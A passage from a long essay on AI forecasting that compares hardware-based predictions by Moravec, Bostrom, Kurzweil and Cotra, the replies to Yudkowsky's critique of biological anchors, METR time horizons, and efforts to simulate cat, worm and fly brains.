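| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 in a $10 million machine before 2010, in a $1,000 one by 2030 | Right | Machines surpass humans in every important way within about 50 years | Open until 2038 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Parity before superhuman machines; no date of his own | Right so far, on Moravec's estimate | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open until 2030 |
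| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 in a $1,000 machine in the 2020s | About right | Human-level programs soon after the hardware | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 in a supercomputer by 2004–2008, 10^17 by 2015–2024 | Right | Superintelligence by 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2000 | 2 × 10^16 in a $1,000 machine in about 2020 | Wrong | None from hardware alone | No date to test |

Kurzweil's hardware prediction was clearly wrong. In 2022 the graphics card was still about 250 times too slow, and at 15 months per doubling, graphics cards would need another ten years to catch up. He expected a thousandfold increase between 2020 and 2030, which requires a doubling every 12 months rather than every 15. Over 20 doublings, that difference adds up to five years.

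No predicted date for machines surpassing human intelligence has yet proved right. The thirty years in Vinge's main prediction ended in 2023, though his wider range of dates has not yet passed. Bostrom's guess about neuroscience was wrong. He had dismissed backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, because he thought it did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons. Engineers later used it to train networks with billions of connections, without first learning how the brain learns. In a 2008 postscript, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

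People disagree about what Moravec predicted in 1988. Yudkowsky reads him as forecasting human-level AI for about 2010, which would make him plainly wrong. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called this reading uncharitable and quoted the passage in which Moravec gives separate dates for a $10 million machine and a $1,000 one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, skimmed the book again and found that Moravec predicted human-equivalent power on a personal computer in 40 years and machines ahead of humans in every important way within 50. The two readings of the book are 20 years apart because the earlier date is for the $10 million machine and the later one is for the $1,000 machine. The writer Gwern Branwen read Moravec's 1998 paper as treating hardware as a precondition, without committing to how long the programs would take.

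The formula has forecast hardware well. That success has done little to improve forecasts of when machines will surpass humans, because most of them give a range of decades that someone could have named without considering hardware.

### From running power to training compute

By 2020, AI companies were using far more computation to train a model than to run it once. A forecast based on the computing power needed to run a brain leaves out the computation used in training. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to include it when estimating when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. TAI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

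Her main method had four steps:

1. Estimate how large a neural network has to be to do what a brain does, and how much computing it uses per second.
2. Estimate how many examples a network of that size needs in order to learn.
3. Multiply these, along with the length of each example, to get the training compute.
4. Find the year in which somebody can afford it, given falling hardware prices, rising budgets and better algorithms.

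Yudkowsky gives her central figures as about 10^16 operations per second for the network and 10^13 training updates. If each update covers one second of activity, the total is 10^29 operations. A machine that could run the network in real time would need more than 300,000 years to train it. If the network has to run for a whole day before its performance can be scored, the total is nearly 100,000 times larger.

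Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The lowest uses the computing that a brain does while a child grows up. At 10^15 operations per second for 20 years, this is about 6 × 10^23 operations. She set her own figure higher because machines may learn less efficiently than children. Other anchors use a network as large as the brain, or one with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome can hold. The highest uses all the computing that nervous systems did during evolution. Yudkowsky recalls an earlier argument in which somebody put this at roughly 10^43 operations. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

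Although the date depends only on the logarithm of the computing power required, uncertainty about that amount matters more here. Going from 6 × 10^23 to 10^43 takes about 64 doublings, or 96 years at 18 months each. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the weight given to each anchor, which is a matter of judgement.

The date also depends on several trends at once, and their rates add up. If hardware doubles every 18 months while better algorithms halve the training compute needed every two and a half years, the gap between available and required compute halves about every 11 months. If the algorithms need only one year per halving, that falls to about seven months, and a millionfold gap closes in 12 years instead of 19. Rising budgets close it faster still. Cotra assumed that algorithms would halve the training compute needed every two to three years, and Yudkowsky suspected that this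 was the sort of number that can be adjusted to make a model produce a respectable date.

Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors*, gives Cotra's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra circulated the report as a draft, and in the note announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called her numbers "very much in flux".

### Yudkowsky's objection

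Yudkowsky wrote his essay as dialogues with imaginary versions of Moravec, Cotra's employer and others. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how fast computing power grows, how fast people learn to build AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph only for the first. Biology supplies one data point, the computing power that evolution needed with its very strange methods, but engineers cannot infer from it how much they will need with theirs.

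Yudkowsky compares computing power with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year in which engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argues that they use operations just as differently, and that comparing their operations seems reasonable only because we know so little about either side.

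The analogy is a good objection to the claim that equal resources must give equal ability. It is a weaker objection to using computing power in forecasts. Computers had 20 watts from the start, and more watts alone never made a program cleverer, but more computing has often made programs better.

Yudkowsky's historical argument is harder to answer. When Moravec wrote *Mind Children*, programmers mostly wrote a program and ran it, and few expected a separate training phase that would use billions of times as much computing as running the program. As late as 2007, the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 small models. Nobody then had a standard way of turning much more computing into much better results. Moravec could not have known that he should estimate training compute. Yudkowsky expects the next change of method to make Cotra's quantities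 as irrelevant as Moravec's, and probably to reduce the computing AI needs, since knowledge accumulates and researchers look for ways to use less.

He also checked her assumption about algorithms against the past. If their efficiency doubles every two to three years, the methods of 2006 with about 50 times the computing power should have matched the best systems of 2021. He thought this absurd, because researchers in 2006 could barely train networks of more than a few layers and could not have made good use of the extra computing power.

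In the essay, Yudkowsky also makes fun of the median date in Cotra's 2020 report, which was about 2050. The writer Charles Platt had observed that AI enthusiasts always predict that machines will surpass humans in thirty years. The match is a reason for suspicion, but a sound method can also produce a date thirty years away. Yudkowsky's own youthful record was no better. He admits in the essay that in 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic estimate for when an AI would improve itself beyond human control.

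### The replies

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called Cotra's method the best available way to make a best guess. He later conceded most of the specific criticisms he had heard, and in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defended a more modest use of the method. He argued that if even some of the extreme anchors become affordable this century, very late dates need a special explanation.

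Yudkowsky denied that the anchors give even a soft upper bound, because nobody had shown that the assumed kind of network could reach human intelligence at any size. His imaginary opponent replies that if such a network could, the estimate is an upper bound, since better ideas can only bring the date forward. If it could not, the estimate might be too low, and Yudkowsky cannot also call it a predictable overestimate. Yudkowsky granted that there was "some justice" in this. He answered that the anchors were uninformative, and that he thought the dates were too late for quite different reasons.

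Carl Shulman, a longtime AI forecasting researcher, defended computing power as the main input to AI progress. He argued that over the field's history computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and human labour by only a few, and that on plausible accounts hardware explained more of the progress. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy replied that algorithms can improve even when the amount of labour stays constant. She asked whether older methods of searching through moves could match the Go program AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra computing. Mark Xu suggested that both were partly right, because each algorithm has a range in which more computing helps, and much of what new algorithms do is extend that range.

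Christiano used measurements from chess to compare the contributions of hardware and software. With a modern program, an entrant could have won the 1995 computer championship while spending about 50 times less on computing than the winner did. With modern hardware, the entrant could have spent well over 1,000 times less, so hardware contributed more than software by this measure. Software looks more important if the goal is the standard of 2015, because no realistic amount of extra computing would bring the old programs up to that level. The share of progress due to hardware therefore depends on the level of ability a forecaster chooses, and nobody has measured it for human-level AI.

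In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander credited the report with predicting the AI boom and found that its assumptions had mostly held up better than its challengers', but he judged that a date around the 2050s was no longer plausible. He wrote that current discussion centers on dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates are mostly confined to people who expect present methods to fail. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the report's date was too late, though this does not show that the whole method was worthless.

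Cotra has since joined METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. On 14 January 2026 she made forecasts for the year. The following month, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her forecasts about software engineering were "much too conservative".

### What forecasters use in 2026

Brain comparisons have largely dropped out of the discussion. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) covers revenue, a mathematical breakthrough, AI's role in building AI and its trouble running a business, but has no heading on the brain. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, commonly means AI with human-level general intelligence.) Its evidence includes METR's graph of time horizons.

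An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR gives a set of tasks to human experts and AI systems, then finds the length at which a system succeeds half the time. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 214 minutes. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

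Yudkowsky guessed in 2021 that enlarging the GPT design alone would bring it to about GPT-4's level and not much further. AI systems have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but companies have done more than enlarge the design. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) interprets GPT-5 as some evidence that OpenAI was getting more from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, than from bigger initial training. Yudkowsky may therefore have been right about the limits of enlarging the design, but his guess would still be of little use for predicting what the companies would achieve.

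The date formula also works for time horizons, with task length in place of computing power. Redwood Research used a doubling time of 170 days and calculated that systems would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. Four years is 8.6 doublings, so the starting horizon must have been about 25 minutes. Redwood had little confidence in extrapolating that far, because growth in computing might slow near the end of the period and horizons might start to grow faster than exponentially.

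METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, reported that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Growing from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours requires 3.4 doublings, which would take ten months at the faster rate and 22 at the slower. Growing from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take 1.7 years at the faster rate and 3.7 at the slower.

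Time horizons have an advantage over brain comparisons because they measure what hardware and programs achieve together. But both methods require a forecaster to decide what number counts as human-level. No measurement has established which time horizon that would be, and a system that completes month-long software tasks may or may not be able to do a manager's job.

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower event, the arrival of the automated coder. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and that his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. A later update reported slightly shorter timelines again. The project's original model used time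 horizons to set how much "effective compute" (computing adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder needs, so the forecast still uses computing power, but without a comparison to the brain.

Forecasts in general vary much more widely. In late July 2026, the community forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May and published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts.

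Part of the gap of more than twenty years comes from definitions. The institute's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, while an automated coder has to replace the programmers at one company. Kokotajlo's 2028 and the institute's experts' 2050 could both be right if it takes two decades to go from automating software to automating all the other occupations.

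## What computing power does not supply

### A dog at high speed

A machine with more computing power can run the same program faster. In 1993, Vinge asked how much a mind could gain from speed alone. He imagined running a dog's mind very fast and wondered whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours.

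Vinge's question was rhetorical, but he thought speed had some value. He expected that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would find a way out, since he would have nearly two years to think for each of their minutes. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would require more than greater speed, and he found it hard to say what it would be like. He suspected that many speculations about superintelligence described only the weak kind.

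In *Re: Genius dogs*, a message to an internet mailing list, Sandberg (1997) made the distinction more exact. He defined quantitative intelligence as the ability to solve many problems in a given time, and qualitative intelligence as the ability to come up with good solutions. Speeding up a mind increases only the quantitative kind. His example was an uploaded dog, one whose brain has been copied into a computer, which would still be a dog after thousands of years.

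Another member of the list, Hal Finney, made the same claim about people. Hara Ra (1997), in another *Re: Genius dogs* post, quotes him as arguing that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long they thought. Finney and Sandberg were relying on intuition, since nobody can run either experiment. Their claim also concerns only what a mind would discover by itself. An ordinary student today can solve problems that defeated the best mathematicians of antiquity, because other people found the methods and wrote them down.

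### Twenty poodles and a Turing machine

Sandberg was answering *Genius dogs*, a message from the day before in which Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain, or a dog's, would be a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. Bostrom thought that even dogs could perform like geniuses if given the right program to carry out.

His argument uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a long tape divided into squares, each blank or holding a symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. At each step the machine follows a rule from a fixed table, chosen according to the symbol under the head and which of a few internal states the machine is in. The rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, or that the machine should stop.

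Two rules are enough to add one to a binary number, starting at the right-hand end:

- If the square shows 1, write 0 and move one square to the left.
- If the square shows 0 or is blank, write 1 and stop.

If the tape reads 1011 (eleven), the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 before them to a 1, which gives 1100 (twelve). An animal could follow both rules without knowing what a number is.

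Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can read a description of any other Turing machine from the tape and do what that machine would do. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a universal machine with enough tape and time can carry out any procedure that consists of exact mechanical steps. Bostrom assumed that whatever a brain does is such a procedure, and set aside the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that it is not. A person of normal intelligence can act as a universal Turing machine, given enough scrap paper, time and patience.

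Bostrom's recipe replaces the person with dogs:

1. Take twenty poodles and teach them the basic operations of a Turing machine. Coloured lights give them the input, and they answer by pushing with a paw. Bostrom allowed a few months for this.
2. Copy their brains into a "Jupiter brain", an imaginary computer the size of a planet.
3. Feed the symbols on a virtual tape into each dog's virtual optic nerve, and read its answer from its virtual motor nerves.
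4. Write the instructions along one side of the tape, so that the dogs don't have to remember them.
5. Use the answer that most of the dogs give, because a bored dog makes mistakes but all twenty will not get bored at the same moment. Give any dog that disagrees with the majority a virtual electric shock.
6. Have the dogs run a general algorithm for intelligence, or a simulation of the brain of a human genius.

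The group now gives a genius's answers, although no dog is any cleverer than before. If somebody replaces the genius's program with the two rules for adding one, the same dogs at the same speed can only count. Only the program has changed, so the difference in ability must come from it. Sandberg accepted this, writing that the dogs are no more intelligent than our neurons and that the intelligence exists at a higher level. The recipe is therefore compatible with his claim about the uploaded dog, whose own thinking never improves.

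The recipe also shows that a count of operations is a poor guide to how fast a system can do a particular task. Twenty dogs' brains together have slightly more computing power than one human brain if we scale by volume, and about half as much if we scale by number of neurons. Suppose that the genius's brain performs 10^15 operations per second and that the dogs, working at their natural speed, perform one. The dogs would need about 30 million years to reproduce one second of the genius's thought. A real Turing machine would be slower still, since it takes many steps to do one multiplication. Two systems with similar computing power therefore differ in speed by a factor of at least 10^15 on the same task, because nearly all of the computing in the dogs' brains is used for the dogs' own mental and bodily functions rather than for the simulation.

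Bostrom's poodle example assumes that somebody will have the program, which the hardware argument has to establish. He guessed that a general algorithm for intelligence could be short enough for a person to memorise, perhaps a description of a neural network's layout and a simple learning rule. If so, the program might well arrive soon after the hardware. But the example is no evidence for this guess, because the poodles would run an enormous program just as they would a short one.

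### How far speed goes in chess

Chess makes it possible to calculate what extra speed is worth to a fixed program. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each. A program that looks one half-move ahead (one player's turn) examines 35 positions, a program that looks two half-moves ahead examines 35 × 35 = 1,225, and a program that looks *d* half-moves ahead examines 35^d. A machine that is *k* times faster can therefore look further ahead in the same time by

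extra half-moves = log *k* / log 35

For a thousandfold speed-up, this is 3 / 1.54, or about 1.9.

Programs can do better by pruning. Once a program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies. If it always happens to try the best moves first, it examines only about as many positions as if each turn offered roughly six moves (√35). The same speed-up then adds twice as many half-moves.

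| Speed-up | Extra half-moves, no pruning | Extra half-moves, ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 times | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 million times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 1 billion times | 5.8 | 11.7 |

Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second. The philosopher John Searle, writing in The New York Review of Books in April 1999, cited press accounts that it looked twelve half-moves ahead, and much further in some positions. With ideal pruning, searching twelve half-moves ahead means examining about 4 billion positions, which would take Deep Blue about 18 seconds. Without pruning, the search would take more than 500 years. To search 24 half-moves ahead in 18 seconds, even with ideal pruning, a machine would have to be nearly two billion times faster. If hardware speed doubled every 18 months, reaching that speed would take 46 years.

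Those extra half-moves do make a program stronger, because a deeper search finds traps that a shallower one misses. Speed in chess therefore improves the quality of the answers as well as their number, contrary to Sandberg's rule that a faster mind only solves more problems. Chess is an exception because programmers had a method for converting extra positions into better moves. Nobody knows of a comparable method that would let a dog's mind learn physics from extra years of life.

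Deep Blue's speed was also useful only for chess. It scored the final positions in its search using what IBM claimed were about 8,000 factors, such as the arrangement of the pawns and how freely the pieces could move. People had worked out these factors for chess, and they have no meaning in another game or in a cluttered room. Searle wrote that the real contest was between Kasparov and a team of engineers and programmers. Moravec argued that owners can reprogram a general-purpose machine when the task changes but have to replace a specialised one.

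### Searle against Kurzweil

In his article, a review of Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Searle mainly argued against the idea that faster computers would become conscious, with experiences of their own. He argued that Deep Blue did not know it was playing chess, or anything else, and that it shuffled symbols that meant something only to its programmers.

Searle used a chess version of his Chinese Room argument to argue that running a program is never enough for understanding. In the original, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. In the chess version, the man follows rules for handling meaningless symbols and wins games without knowing what chess is. Searle compared a simulated brain to a simulated stomach, which cannot digest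 a pizza.

In a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in May, Kurzweil called the review a caricature. He repeated that computing power was necessary but not sufficient, and wrote that his main thesis was about how engineers would learn to organise it, by examining the brain in microscopic detail and re-creating its processes. He also argued that the understanding in the Chinese Room is spread across the whole program and the man's billions of notes. The man is only the central processor, so expecting him to understand Chinese is like expecting a single neuron to understand English. Kurzweil answered the pizza example by saying that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza.

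Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, also placed the understanding in the changing pattern of symbols on paper. He estimated that the man in Searle's Chinese room would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work to produce each second of genuinely intelligent conversation. Searle replied to Kurzweil that the whole system has no more access to the meaning of the symbols than the man has. He added that "functionally equivalent" is ambiguous, since a pocket calculator is equivalent to a person in the answers it gives but not in the conscious thinking a person does to reach them.

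The man in Searle's Chinese Room does the same job as the poodles, and Sandberg joked in his reply to Bostrom about being dragged off to the room. Bostrom and Searle could agree about everything such a system does and still disagree about whether it understands anything. A forecast of when machines will outperform humans does not depend on whether the machines understand. Searle himself separated the two questions when he assumed, for the sake of argument, that Kurzweil was right about the growth of computing power and about everything computers would be able to do with it. Someone can therefore accept Searle's whole argument and still expect machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030, and believing that a simulated brain would be conscious is no reason to expect one soon.

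Kurzweil had granted in the book that brute force also needs the right "formulas". He expected people to finish finding them within a few more decades, because evolution had taken a few billion years to find them and humans had made a good start in a few thousand. This comparison of speeds leaves out how much work remains. In his letter he relied instead on copying the brain, but Searle objected that the book contained almost nothing about how the brain works. Of Searle's objections, this one matters for ability, because if engineers are to get the program by copying brains, its arrival depends on progress in neuroscience, which has no trend line like the one for chips.

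### IBM's cat

Some of the world's largest computers have run models of animal brains. In November 2009, an IBM team led by the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cerebral cortex. The team ran it on Dawn, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009, *The Cat is Out of the Bag*). The model had about 1.6 billion neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses, according to Modha (2009) in *Archives for 2009*. It ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than a real brain, though another passage gives the slowdown as 83 times.

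Dawn performed 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, five times Moravec's figure for a whole human brain. It was still too slow because the program calculated the state of every simulated cell in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, which takes far more computation than Moravec allowed for. The IBM team estimated that a model of this kind the size of a human brain would need more than 10^18 FLOP/s to run in real time.

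When the team stimulated the model, activity spread through its layers of simulated cortex in a pattern much like those in animal experiments. The model also sometimes alternated between active and quiet periods, as a sleeping brain does. But it showed none of a cat's behavior, and Modha wrote that the simulated cat "does not chase the rat".

Low speed cannot explain this. A simulation that runs 1,000 times too slowly should still produce a ten-second chase, spread over nearly three hours. McCarthy had used the same reasoning against Moravec in 1976. Between December 2006 and November 2009, IBM's models grew about 200-fold, from 8 million neurons to 1.6 billion, without acquiring any animal's behaviour. They lacked the right wiring. The team had connected the neurons largely according to statistics from a study of cat cortex, so the model had roughly the right number of connections between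 each kind of cell, but not the particular connections that a cat grows and then adjusts as it learns. Modha acknowledged that neuroscience could not yet provide a recipe for wiring a cognitive system.

Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain project in Switzerland, sent IBM's chief technology officer an open letter calling the announcement a hoax. According to Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation* (2009), he said the model did not even reach the level of an ant's brain. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as 'Hoax' by Rival Scientist* (2009) summarises his technical complaint that IBM had used "point neurons", which have no branches or detailed ion channels, and that its synapses were trivial.

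Modha had not claimed to have built a cat's mind. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that he corrected every journalist who called his work a cat brain and insisted on "cat-scale". The work won a prize for high-performance computing, and IEEE Spectrum defended it as high-performance computing. Markram himself had promised in 2009, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, but the deadline passed without one.

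In later, larger-scale work at IBM, Modha (2012) reported a network of 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses that ran 388 times slower than real time. It had about three-quarters as many neurons as a human brain, but each had only about 250 synapses, far fewer than a real neuron. Like the earlier work, the simulation tested computers and chip designs and produced no human behaviour.

### A worm with 302 neurons

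If the cat simulation lacked only a wiring diagram, a small worm should have been easy to simulate. *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986, biologists published a wiring diagram of its nervous system that included about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 direct electrical junctions between cells.

By any of the brain estimates, computing power is not the obstacle to simulating the worm. At Moravec's 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, the simulation would take 0.3 MIPS, and he rated the original 1984 Macintosh at 0.5 MIPS. Even if every neuron needed its own seven-layer network, as in the calculation that gave 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a human brain, the simulation would take about 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. A laptop that performs 10^13 FLOP/s could run it in real time.

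The worm uses its few neurons to crawl forwards and backwards, follow traces of chemicals towards food, seek out the temperature it prefers and learn to avoid smells it associates with harm. When its food disappears, it searches nearby with sharp turns, then searches further away. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to reproduce the whole animal in software. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenWorm's model could demonstrate basic crawling. Following chemicals, seeking warmth and learning were still future goals. Signals in the model passed from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm could not respond to its own movements.

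The wiring diagram does not show how strongly each synapse acts or how each cell responds. Researchers have measured the electrical behaviour of only a small share of the worm's ion channels, and OpenWorm filled many gaps with values from other animals. The diagram also leaves out chemical signals that travel outside the synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 small proteins that carry such signals. In 2023, Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of cells. Signals often took routes that researchers would not have predicted from the wiring diagram.

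Recording the missing information is difficult because the worm bends and squirms. In one of the larger studies, researchers filmed about 60 freely moving worms and tracked about 150 neurons in the head, taking fewer than two images per second. No published dataset covers 90% of the worm's neurons at once.

Simulations of the worm have made some progress. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm connects its neurons to a simulated body and surroundings, and it reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl and simple responses to sensory input. In the same year, Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modelling the biology. Their networks could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds but did not model behaviour.

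### Flies

In 2009, IEEE Spectrum observed that nobody had simulated even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. Philip Shiu and colleagues came close in 2024, with a model of about 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They took the connections from a map of one fly's brain, which other researchers had made by slicing the brain very thinly and photographing the slices with an electron microscope.

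The model's neurons are about as simple as the ones Markram had ridiculed. Each adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. Every neuron had the same settings, and the researchers set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by one number, which they found by trial and error and used for the whole brain (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding.

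This suggests that Markram was wrong about what IBM's cat simulation most needed, at least for simple reflexes. Crude neurons with accurate wiring reproduced part of an animal's behaviour, while IBM's crude neurons with statistical wiring reproduced none. Dawn could easily have run the fly model in 2009 if anyone had had the wiring map.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, announced that it had connected his model to a simulated body. The virtual fly walks, rubs its front legs together and drinks from a bowl. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), every 15 milliseconds the program turns events such as contact with food into currents in the matching sensory neurons, lets the activity spread and reads the result from a few neurons that lead towards the body. Two types of these neurons control turning, a third sets the forward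 speed and a fourth extends the mouthparts.

The body model contributes more to the simulated fly's behavior than the announcement suggests. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* points out that the original scan covered only the fly's brain, so Eon could not trace the real motor neurons. Instead, Eon connected the brain's signals to movement patterns in the body model. These signals determine when the fly walks and where it turns, but not how its six legs move. The brain's synapses never change, so the fly cannot form long-term memories. Its vision depends on a separate model, and Eon said this part was unfinished. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had published the code for the brain but not for the link to the body, which was the new part.

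The MaleCNS map, released in 2026, fills one of these gaps. It covers about 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Programmers soon posted videos of fly brains that seemed to play video games. Mineault examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensing to moving. One programmer, whose demonstration used the rhythm game Beat Saber, admitted that it had learned one track and failed on others. Some programmers had trained a flexible controller on top of the fly's wiring, which Mineault thought made the wiring irrelevant.

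These models need very little hardware. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (boat.horse, 2026), a hobbyist's account, describes a simulation of all 166,700 neurons that gets visual input from a webcam and drives a small walking machine. It runs on one consumer graphics card, about one and a half times faster than a real fly's nervous system. The neurons that would move the fly's legs control only the speed of the machine's left and right sides.

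Moravec estimated that a robot with 100 MIPS had the mental power of a housefly, and personal computers passed that mark in 1997. Nearly thirty years later, no program does everything a fly does. If the Macintosh had enough power to match a worm, the delay there is more than forty years. The delay between hardware and program can be measured in only a few cases, and these two count against the premise that programs soon follow hardware.

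Slow progress in brain emulation is weaker evidence against Moravec's argument than it seems. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, so the delay partly reflects a lack of effort. Moravec was also thinking of programs that do an animal's work by any method, whether or not they copy its brain. His example of a robot with a fly's computing power was Navlab, a van that could follow roads, which is arguably as hard as much of what a fly does.

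For larger brains, Zanichelli and colleagues consider missing data a more fundamental limit than hardware. They estimate that simulating a mouse's brain takes about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. One modern data-centre chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. Eon said in March that it planned to emulate a mouse within two years. The largest piece of mouse brain that anybody has densely mapped at the level of synapses is a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole. Learning also matters more in mammals than in flies. Wiring is similar from one fly to the next and determines much of what a fly does, whereas a map of a dog's brain would have to include what that particular dog had learned.

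Computing power could not replace the maps, but it has helped to produce them. In the 1970s the biologists who mapped the worm tried a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, found it inadequate and went back to tracing neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. Their project took 15 years and cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Programs that learned to recognise the outlines of cells now do most of the tracing, and in recent work on young zebrafish the cost has fallen to about $100 per neuron.

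## What more computing power has brought

Tracing neurons is one of many jobs that programs took over only after computers became much faster. Moravec collected earlier cases in the 1990s, and the argument that machines' abilities grow with computing power starts from them.

### Robot vision and the thirty-year stall

Moravec's main example was robot vision, which had progressed from following white lines with 1 MIPS to following roads with 100 MIPS. With 1,000 MIPS, a program could build a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings. He expected 10,000 MIPS to be enough to find objects in clutter, such as one part in a bin of parts.

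Researchers had already written programs for the bin of parts. These took about an hour on 10-MIPS machines, so a machine a thousand times faster would run them in less than four seconds, which would make them useful to a robot. McCarthy had asked Moravec for this kind of slow demonstration in 1976. But Moravec placed each step of his ladder according to such successes, so the ladder leaves out any task that nobody had found a way to do at any speed.

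Faster machines also let programs learn more of what programmers had previously built by hand. At about 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from 1992, used a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special circuitry. It had learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers.

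Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, so AI should have improved enormously in that time if ability follows computing power. Moravec answered that AI programs had stayed near 1 MIPS because researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A 1-MIPS Vax cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, a Sun workstation of about the same speed cost $10,000 a few years later, and by 1990 a $1,000 personal computer could do as much. The computing power available to a typical AI program then rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In 1996 the program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, and would have needed almost five years at 1 MIPS.

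Computer chess serves as a rough control group, because sponsors such as IBM and Cray lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the stall. Chess programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. Moravec attributed the rise mainly to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore, but also to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions.

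The comparison is suggestive, but chess differed from the rest of AI in more than hardware. It also attracted talented programmers and chip designers. And it suited fast search unusually well, which was part of Hanson's objection in 1998.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

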